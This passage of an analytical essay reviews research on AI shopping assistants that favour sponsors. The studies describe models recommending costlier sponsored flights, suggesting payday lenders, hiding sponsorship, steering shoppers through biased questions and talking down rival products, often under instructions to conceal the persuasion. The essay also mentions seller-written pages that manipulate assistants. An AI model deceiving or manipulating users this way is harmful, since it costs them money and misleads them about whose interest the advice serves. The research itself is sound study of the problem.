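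**A manipulated person may still be autonomous.** Klenk and Hancock (2019) raise this objection to the third premise in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that reminds people of their goals, points out where social expectations have shaped them, and prompts them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends and starts preparing for a triathlon. She responds to reasons and endorses her new life, so she is autonomous by standard philosophical tests. Yet the app seems to have an excessive hold over her, and Klenk and Hancock conclude that it manipulates her without reducing her autonomy.

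A reader who thinks Breakthrough merely helps Cordula to reflect can reject the example. The app also differs from a sales assistant because its whole purpose is to make her examine her reasons. But Klenk and Hancock sensibly conclude from the example that anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy should provide evidence. An experimenter could tell buyers exactly how an assistant had chosen its pitch, then ask whether they still stood by the purchase and their reasons for it. If nearly all of them did, the third premise would look weak for everyday shopping. Even that result would not be conclusive, because the assistant may have talked them into that endorsement too.

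**Users may endorse the influence.** People pay for coaching and weight-loss programmes partly because they want someone to push them. Similarly, a student can ask a recommender to push her to do more mathematics. The fourth premise seems to imply that this influence is objectionable even if she freely consents to it and benefits from it.

Susser and colleagues answer that people care about making their own choices, even imperfect ones. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better, and who feels more strongly still about choosing his own career. The comparison also suggests that the wrong is small when the choice is small, as with buying a vacuum cleaner, which few people see as self-expression. Susser and colleagues worry less about any single purchase than about manipulation becoming a normal part of daily life,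 because the small losses of autonomy would then add up.

Consent answers the fourth premise when the user has set the goal and knows roughly what methods to expect. The student who asks for more mathematics meets both conditions. A shopper who opens a free assistant usually meets neither, and if the assistant is rewarded for sales, its goal is the shop's. When Ana asked for help choosing a vacuum cleaner, she did not agree to let the shop use her embarrassment to sell her the more expensive one.

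## Whose interest the assistant serves when a product is sponsored

Before Ana asks a shop's assistant about vacuum cleaners, the shop has given it instructions in a system prompt, a text that customers normally never see. The shop might tell the assistant to be polite, or to favour brands that pay the shop a commission. If a cheaper vacuum cleaner suits Ana better but the shop earns more from a more expensive one, the assistant has a conflict of interest.

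In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe seven situations in which an assistant could put the company's interests before the user's. They draw on American advertising law and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs.

| What the assistant does | Example |
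|---|---|
| Recommends the worse option | Suggests a $1,300 flight when a similar one costs $600 |
| Interrupts a decided purchase | Brings up a sponsored airline after the customer has asked to book another |
| Flatters the sponsored option | Praises the sponsored flight without evidence |
| Hides a drawback | Leaves out the sponsored flight's higher price |
| Hides the sponsorship | Doesn't mention that the airline pays the website |
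| Promotes a service the user doesn't need | Advertises a study app to someone whose maths problem it can solve itself |
| Promotes something harmful | Suggests a payday lender to someone who is short of rent |

### Two flights to Mumbai

Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models from seven families. They had each model act as the assistant on a flight-booking website and instructed it, in the system prompt, to prioritise flights from three randomly chosen sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two other wordings of the instruction gave similar results.

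In another test, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The researchers recorded whether the model mentioned the sponsored flight anyway and, if it did, whether it praised that flight more highly and disclosed the sponsorship. A further test replaced the travel website with a general assistant whose system prompt named two payday lenders, companies that make very expensive short-term loans. The user had an urgent money problem, such as overdue car repairs or a relative who needed insulin.

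The table gives results for five of the models. The ranges cover richer and poorer customers and, where the researchers tested both, answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Suggests the dearer sponsored flight | Brings it up after the customer has chosen | Praises it more, if brought up | Hides the sponsorship, if brought up | Suggests a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
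| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% | at least 60% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to suggest the more expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship when it brought up the sponsored flight. (Its rate of bringing up that flight is lower in the paper's text than in the paper's table, at 28% to 50%.) GPT-5.1 never advertised a study app to users with maths problems, but it usually suggested a payday lender to users in financial trouble.

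The researchers found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers. When models brought up the sponsored flight, they hid the price in 21% of cases and the sponsorship in 65%. Most of the models that hid the price most often were older ones, such as GPT-3.5.

The deploying company's instructions partly justify a model in merely mentioning a sponsored flight. A human agent at a travel website would also mention partner airlines, and a business could hardly use an assistant that ignored its instructions. The mention also does little harm if the model gives the fare and discloses the sponsorship. This defence is much weaker for the payday loans, because the system prompt told the model to promote the lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could therefore have followed the instruction perfectly without ever mentioning the lenders.

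### Richer and poorer customers

Each request came with a detail suggesting that the customer was well-off, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or senior lawyer, or poorer, such as a job in a warehouse or fast-food restaurant. On average, models suggested the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, 62 percentage points. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but its gap is at least 47 points in all of them. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike.

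These customers differed in more than wealth. The well-off ones were flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had to deal with a landlord or a sick relative's care, so a model might have been responding to the reason for the trip. To measure the effect of money more directly, Wu and colleagues told the models how much the customer had and what commission the website earned. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

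P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ).

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the sponsored and unsponsored fares, *w* is the customer's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A high β means that the model gives weight to the cost to the customer, and a high γ means that it gives weight to the company's commission. If the fares are $1,350 and $600, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a customer with $5,000 but only 0.4% for one with $200,000. At a commission rate of 10%, the company earns $135 on the sponsored fare in both cases.

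Most models responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. On a common scale, the coefficients for wealth (β) and commission (γ) were 0.81 and 0.35 for GPT-5.1 when it reasoned first, and 2.57 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. These models were therefore not simply maximising the website's income. They seem to have been more likely to follow the instruction to favour sponsors when the customer could afford the cost.

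The neurosurgeon also pays about $750 more for a similar flight, so both customers lose the same amount of surplus. The models did not reliably protect people with very little money either. They still suggested the more expensive flight 21% of the time on average when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

### Repeating the tests

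In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models. Ten were open models, whose weights anyone can download, and two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. The open models suggested the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, with rates from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models suggested the sponsored flight more often to well-off customers.

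The first attempt at the reproduction had gone badly wrong. Maier and colleagues had written their software from the published description and made three errors that each moved a result by tens of percentage points:

- They let the language model that graded the replies write only 64 tokens. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the rate of sponsored suggestions came out at 4.7%.
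- Some models put their answer in a different data field from the one the software read, so it stored an empty reply.
- The grading model could see the other model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "sponsoring partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the customer, and the rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, when the original paper had led the researchers to expect about 96%.

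Even after these corrections, the figures depended on which model graded the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the same 1,000 open-model replies as sponsored suggestions, while an open model classified 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. The exact percentages in both papers are therefore less reliable than the large differences between models.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the wealth experiment on GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored suggestions by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points, but most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000. In most trials, $500 was not enough to buy even the cheaper ticket.

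They also say that their estimate of GPT-3.5's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. But the two numbers appear to be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%, while the 0.86 looks like a probability already. The agreement is therefore looser than they suggest, though GPT-3.5 clearly favours the sponsor in both studies.

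In the payday-loan test, the open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from simple keyword matching, which flagged the lenders' names and general phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promotion. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that such errors made up less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

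### Asking for a comparison table

A user can partly counteract the system prompt. In the two-flight test, Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored suggestions, ten open models | Sponsored suggestions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
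| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, and its effect hardly depended on which model graded the replies. It also worked better than changing the system prompt. When the researchers used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it still suggested the sponsored flight in 26% of trials, down from 45%. Wu and colleagues had found that such an instruction could even backfire, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often suggesting the sponsored option more than 90% of the time.

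The paper's title overstates the table's role, because the request for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that instruction worked nearly as well without a table, and nobody tested the table alone. The request also suits flights better than most purchases. Someone choosing a vacuum cleaner may not want the cheapest, and a table helps only if the assistant includes the products and features that matter.

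Maier and colleagues did not try these requests in the payday-loan test. They doubt that comparison would help there, because someone who needs rent money within days cannot shop around. A user also has to suspect a problem before asking for a table.

### Steering with a question

An assistant can favour a sponsor before it recommends anything, through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored pair of headphones is more comfortable than a rival pair, the rival pair sounds better, and their batteries last equally long. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and hardly at all about batteries will truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant will suggest the sponsored pair.

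Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used simulated shoppers to test whether an assistant's questions can steer recommendations toward a sponsored product. A language model asked a question and the shopper answered honestly. The same model then recommended a product in a separate session, without being told which one was sponsored. In 40 test cases, it recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The share rose to 70% when Li instructed the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. The targeted questions left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

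No choices changed under a milder instruction, in which the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should stay helpful. The study shows that a biased question can steer an unbiased recommender, but it gives no evidence that a mild commercial incentive would lead a model to ask such questions. The 40 cases were also variations on one simple design, with two products that each had one advantage.

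This kind of steering would be hard to detect from a transcript. The sponsored headphones would have been the right choice for a shopper who cared most about comfort, and she would have given the same answer as the shopper who cared about sound. In a sample of 20 conversations with targeted questions, an AI judge found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. The judge detected the steering only when it also assessed whether the question had covered the main trade-off between the products.

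### What deployed assistants do

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model to favour a sponsor. The results show how models respond to that instruction, but not that any company gives it.

The largest general assistants officially keep paid content out of their answers. Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed companies' documentation in May 2026 for *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot placed labelled ads below the answer. Google could place ads above, below or, in some countries, within its AI-written search summaries. Perplexity, an AI search company, said advertisers could not pay to appear among its product suggestions. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described auctioning places inside the generated text.

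Official documents are limited evidence, since a company could do more than it discloses. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT shows them separately, below its response. That supports part of OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent of advertising, but nobody can tell from an ad's position whether the advertiser influenced the text above it.

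To examine the advice itself, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 117 questions about physical products from records of real chatbot conversations. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search each question three times, from the Netherlands and without logging in. Among answers that recommended something, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI summaries. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for the summaries.

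The assistants sounded confident, but their recommendations changed when the same question was repeated. Of all the products ChatGPT named in either of two answers to a question, on average only 18% appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for Google's summaries. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

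The audit did not test whether advertisers influenced the advice, but its results show why testing this would be difficult. If ChatGPT starts naming a company's phone after the company begins advertising, the change may be due to chance, so an auditor would need many answers to the same question from before and after. The auditor would also have to test the product that consumers use, whereas researchers often reach models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, as Maier and colleagues did. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API less than a second apart, and the two had only 12% of their displayed source websites in common.

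Paid content can also reach an assistant whose developer sells no ads. Many assistants call outside tools, such as a shop's search service, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). They collected 6,499 ads from these tools' replies, and only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. The assistant's model selects what to pass on from each reply, so it may present a paid result as an ordinary one with no way to distinguish them. The study did not measure what users saw.

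### Pages written for the assistant

Sellers can also bias an assistant by changing what it reads, without paying the company that runs it. Qiu and Mei distinguish this from paid advertising and from a platform favouring its own products, because the remedies differ. Disclosure suits paid advertising, competition law suits self-preference, and manipulation by outsiders is a security problem for the assistant's operator.

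The benchmark *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) shows that adding made-up persuasive cues to the descriptions of inferior options can lead even highly capable models to pass over the best option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites earlier work in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors' products. Each seller has a reason to write such pages, but as more sellers do so, the assistants recommend everyone's products less often.

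## Whether users notice promotion, and what labels do to choice and trust

In experiments with human shoppers, many people missed promotion that a chatbot had worked into its advice, and labelling the promoted products did not clearly change what people chose. This matters because an assistant that favours a sponsor does little damage if shoppers notice the bias and allow for it, and "Sponsored" labels work only if they do. It is less certain that the promotion in these experiments left shoppers worse off.

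### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the fullest test, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles costing up to $10. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly treated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored.

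One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without labelling them as sponsored. The other participants chatted with one of five language models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro). For each request, the model found five suitable books, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row.

The chat had four versions. In the first, the sponsored book came first in the row but kept its normal catalogue description. In the second, the model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never admit doing so. The third had the same aim, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them. In the fourth, the model had to persuade people without arousing suspicion.

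| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after learning the truth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
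| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Position alone made little difference, and the gap between search and a chat that put the sponsored book first could be due to chance. With persuasive descriptions, people picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as in search. The five models did not differ significantly.

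The share of people who chose sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so they don't show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison depends on the two groups being alike. People who saw the labels still chose sponsored books more than twice as often as people who used search.

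Hiding the aim cut the model's advantage over search from 38.8 points to 18.3, largely because the model used fewer of its usual tactics. In the openly persuasive version, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others and much more likely to mention the reader's own tastes. The models also added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, or summarised the unsponsored books flatly without giving a reason to read them.

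These two ways of playing down the alternatives were the tactics most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. The models picked their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations may not be causal. Outright false claims were rare.

### What the detection scores measure

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books the system had seemed to favour. A participant's detection score is the share of their marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

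The 17.9% for active persuasion is an average across the whole group. Only 22.3% reported bias, but the books they marked were sponsored 80.1% of the time, so most of the failure to identify sponsored books came from people who noticed no bias. In the search group, the few who reported bias were right only 24.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

The word "bias" makes the scores harder to interpret. A participant might have noticed that the assistant favoured one book and taken this for good advice. In the labelled group, someone who had read the warning could reasonably think that openly declared promotion was not bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them to the way the chatbot argued. The score of 35.1% is therefore not evidence that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. A simpler question about which books were labelled would have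 shown how many people overlooked them.

In an earlier experiment, researchers asked participants more directly whether they had noticed promotion, and more of them had. For *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain spend up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then say which they would buy. The assistant had hidden instructions to favour one novel subtly, without lying. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched novels if the assistant had favoured the other one.

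When asked whether the bot had tried to influence them towards a particular book, 61% of these participants said yes, and nearly all of those named the right book. Participants had only two books to consider and could earn a bonus for a correct answer. They also knew from the start that the bot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The share of people who report noticing promotion evidently depends a good deal on what they expect and how researchers ask.

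The option the assistant promoted still gained significantly among people who recognised the steering. Some may have recognised it only when asked, after they had chosen, and others may have found the arguments good anyway. In one conversation, the assistant told a reader who liked fantasy that *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats, might suit that taste. It then praised the reader's "adventurous spirit" and recommended the realistic *Norwegian Wood* as a change. It said nothing clearly false about either book, so a fact-check would not have caught the steering.

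### Whether the persuaded readers lost anything

Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and no two groups differed significantly. Participants who had used a persuasive assistant were about as confident in their choice as the others and about as likely to say they would read the book.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. Among the 404 people in the active persuasion group, 26 switched from the book to the dollar and five switched from the dollar to the book. Most of those who had kept their book kept it again.

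This complicates the claim that persuasion harms users. If the assistant had talked people into books they didn't want, many would probably have taken the dollar instead, especially once they knew the truth. Perhaps each reader would have liked several of the five books about equally, in which case the steering would have helped the sponsor a great deal and hardly harmed the reader.

The test could easily have missed a moderate loss, though. Compared with search, persuasion redirected about 39% of participants. If these people had become 10 percentage points less likely to keep their books, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 4 points, less than the margin of error of about 9. Participants also had little value to lose. In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2 to the book, although the books sold for $7.40 on average.

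A more serious problem is that participants made both decisions before reading any of the book, so a glowing description could have raised the value they placed on it regardless of its quality. Participants learned from the debriefing who had been promoting the book, but not whether it was any good. Asking them a month later whether they had finished and enjoyed their book would have been a much better test of welfare.

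Choosing the sponsored books at random also removed one of the main reasons to expect harm. These books were on average as good and as suitable as the rest, and the whole catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so the experiment included nothing equivalent to a product that leaves its buyers worse off. A real sponsor might pay for promotion because its product suits the user, which would probably make persuasion more effective and less harmful. It might also pay because the product has a high margin and would sell badly without promotion.

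The books were free to participants, and the researchers asked them not to search the web for information about the books. Someone spending $350 on a vacuum cleaner would have more reason to be careful and could look up reviews. The models were also given unusually forceful instructions, including "Do not be afraid to be explicit." The 61.2% therefore shows what a company could achieve if it tried, rather than what today's shopping assistants do or what a model trained on sales records would do without such instructions.

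### Spending and browsing

A smaller experiment did measure spending. In *ProMarket*, Zac and Gal describe giving 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep the change. Some used ordinary online search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

People with AI help spent more (over €1 more on average with the steering version), but the products they bought had no better customer ratings. They also trusted the AI less than others trusted ordinary search, and found the task harder. Customer ratings are a crude guide to quality, since a more expensive T-shirt might be softer or last longer than a cheaper one with the same rating. Still, this is better evidence of a loss than the book experiment provides, because the extra money came out of the participants' own payment.

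Part of the increase appeared with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, which had no instructions to raise spending. Zac and Gal think this is because chatbots tend to suggest established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. If so, an assistant's recommendations can lead shoppers to pay more even when no sponsor has influenced them.

Field data suggest that recommendations also affect what people do after the chat. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a panel of people who agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked for cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had not searched for it or visited its pages in the previous week.

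| Within seven days | Same people in earlier weeks | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Opened a page for the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Competing brands that the assistant had left out of the same answers gained far less, and a passing mention had less than half the effect of a recommendation. This makes it unlikely that people were simply shopping more that week. But nobody assigned the recommendations at random, and a person who already had a brand in mind may have steered the conversation towards it. Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases, and they do not disclose the size of the panel. They also work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how AI conversations affect shoppers.

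If the effect is real, much of a recommendation's influence happens outside the chat. A person who opens a retailer's page three days later won't see any label that appeared beside the original advice.

### Advertising inside ordinary answers

People also use chatbots for tasks unrelated to shopping, where they may be less alert to advertising. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that added products to everyday answers. Its software identified the conversation's topic, inferred the user's interests and personality from the chat, and picked one of ten products listed for that topic. It then prompted the language model to work the product into its reply. A participant who asked for a cover letter got one that mentioned making classroom materials with Canva, a design tool.

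The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some used a version without ads, and others used one with unlabelled ads. A third group saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom of each reply that contained an ad. They could click the link to find out why they were seeing the product.

Between 67% and 88% of participants in each advertising group noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised the mentions as advertising. One assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the training sites Coursera and LinkedIn Learning because they were popular and reliable. Others mistook product links for sources. Only about half of the participants who had the labelled version noticed the "Sponsored" link, and at most four clicked on it. Far more asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had lied by denying that it was paid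 to advertise.

When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated it as more helpful and credible with unlabelled ads than with no ads. Labelling the ads lowered its ratings, but it still scored higher on helpfulness and credibility than the ad-free version. Each group had only about 30 people, so some of these differences may be noise.

Most of the hostility appeared later, when the questionnaire turned to advertising. Participants, including those whose own chatbot had shown no ads, then called ads in chatbot answers manipulative and intrusive. Their answers show that people dislike the idea of such ads, but are weaker evidence of how much trust any particular ad destroys. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found similar opposition in a survey of 48 people, of whom 64.6% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable.

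### Why a product label misses slanted advice

An advertising label is meant to tell readers that someone paid for a message, so that they can skip it or believe it a little less. This works reasonably well on a page of search results, because the label marks a box whose text the advertiser controls, and a sceptical reader knows which words to discount.

A "Sponsored" label can lead users to discount an assistant's praise for a product without correcting for its biased descriptions of rivals. Suppose a shopper who read honest descriptions would rate vacuum cleaner A 7 out of 10 and vacuum cleaner B 8. An assistant working for A's maker praises A and plays down B, so she rates A 8 and B 6. She then sees the "Sponsored" label on A and lowers its rating to 7, which fully corrects for the praise. She still buys A, the worse product, because she doesn't know that the description of B was biased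 too.

In the book experiment, the labels marked the sponsored books, but the model had written all five descriptions with the same aim, and the caveats that seemed to matter most were about unlabelled books. Users were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, but not that it would talk down the others. In the labelled version, some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Tang and colleagues compare chatbot ads to endorsements by social media influencers, whose audiences already listen to them. The comparison is useful because a small tag on an influencer's post gives readers very little information about how payment has affected the influencer's opinion.

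### Telling users what the assistant is trying to do

A label could instead describe the assistant's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this in political conversations with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for a policy, following instructions to persuade with facts and keep its goal secret. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

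Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The AI label probably did not reduce the effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, as at least 98% of every group said afterwards. This result matters for regulation because European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

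We can't yet conclude that a statement of aims would halve a shopping assistant's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so most of the effect may have come from the order to conceal making the chatbot look dishonest. People may also resist a political campaign more than a push towards a good novel. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, steering had a large effect even though participants knew that the bot worked for a seller. The experiment had no group without that information, so knowing it may still have reduced the effect somewhat.

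A label that reveals more can also lower trust in the assistant without reducing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but left them about as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to make amends. The result may not carry over to shopping, because being told you were right is more personal than being told to buy a book. Still, it shows that a fall in trust is poor evidence that a label has protected anyone. The clothing buyers who distrusted their AI and spent more anyway suggest the same.

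### Trust that depends on not knowing

A company could object that labels spoil something users like. People rated GPT-4o highly when it included unlabelled ads, and participants in the book experiment rated every version of the chat above the search page. If the products are decent and the ads pay for a free service, disclosing the payment might only make users suspicious of useful advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing the instructions also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, and they note this could discourage public bodies from using chatbots to inform people.

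Trust helps a user only as far as it matches how reliable the advice is. Suppose an assistant answers nine questions out of ten honestly and lets a sponsor shape the tenth answer. A user who doesn't know which answer is sponsored can believe all ten and be misled once, or doubt all ten and lose the benefit of the nine honest ones. An accurate label lowers her trust in the sponsored answer but leaves her better off, because she can be careful with that answer and believe the rest.

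If a user's trust would disappear once she knew about the payment, it is valuable to the company but does not protect her. Such trust is also fragile. Learning about the sponsorship led about 5% of participants in the persuasive chats to give up their books, compared with about 1% of those who had used search. OpenAI reported that its ad test left consumer trust unchanged, but this result is ambiguous because users may have understood and accepted the ads or hardly thought about them.

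The company's objection is strongest when a label makes users doubt the nine honest answers too. A vague notice that "some responses may be influenced by partners" would do that, because it gives users a reason for suspicion without identifying which responses were influenced.

### Keeping ads out of the answer

One way to avoid this problem is to leave the answer unchanged and put a labelled ad next to it, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. The main argument for this design, given by Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *LLMAdBench*, is that it separates how the company makes money from the information the user relies on. The label then covers all the text the advertiser influenced, and the user can discount the ad without doubting the answer.

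Readers seem to prefer ads placed after the chatbot's answer when the ads are labelled. Ai and colleagues took 258 chatbot conversations, inserted the same ad at four different points, and asked people to compare the versions. They converted these comparisons into preference scores that add up to 1, so a position that was neither liked nor disliked would score 0.25. People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer (0.352) to one after it (0.281), but preferred a labelled ad after the answer (0.364) to one late in it (0.252).

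People also said they would be most likely to click the labelled ad at the end, so advertisers may not lose much by accepting that position. But they were only saying which ad they would click if they had to choose one, and advertisers would want to see real clicks.

The book experiment offers some indirect support. Sponsored books gained little when they were listed first but described neutrally, and nearly all the steering came from the model's own writing, so preventing sponsors from influencing that writing should remove most of the effect. An ad outside the answer can still contain a persuasive pitch, but it isn't written in the adviser's voice and can't add caveats to the answer's descriptions of competing products.

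Separating ads from answers works only if the answer is independent. It doesn't help when a shop runs its own assistant and earns more on some products than on others. If the assistant nudges Ana towards the $350 vacuum cleaner because the shop's margin on it is higher, no advertiser has paid for the advice and there is no separate ad to label.

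## Ways to hold a recommender to the user's interest

A shop that earns more on the $350 vacuum cleaner has a reason to push it, whatever labels it displays. One remedy is to train the shop's assistant to pursue a different goal. Another is to keep commercial influence out of its answers and have outsiders check this. A third is to make some kinds of persuasion illegal.

### Adding the user's gain to the goal

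The simplest change is to score an assistant by

platform income + *w* × user surplus.

The weight *w* is how much income the platform would give up for one more dollar of user surplus. At a weight of 0.5, it would give up 50 cents.

In the earlier two-product example, the neutral assistant earned the platform $520 and left 1,000 shoppers $1,300 better off, while the persuasive one earned $1,140 and left them $150 worse off. The neutral assistant scores higher if

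520 + 1,300*w* > 1,140 − 150*w*,

which means that *w* must exceed 620/1,450, or about 0.43. The table gives the scores of all four assistants from that example.

| Weight on user surplus | Neutral | Persuasive | Sells more of B only | Better at matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 1,140 | 1,020 | 780 |
| 0.2 | 780 | 1,110 | 1,130 | 1,170 |
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 1,065 | 1,295 | 1,755 |
| 0.7 | 1,430 | 1,035 | 1,405 | 2,145 |

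Replacing the persuasive assistant with the neutral one costs the platform $620 in income. If the platform can build the matching assistant instead, the cost falls to $360, and a weight of just over 0.17 is enough to make the change worthwhile.

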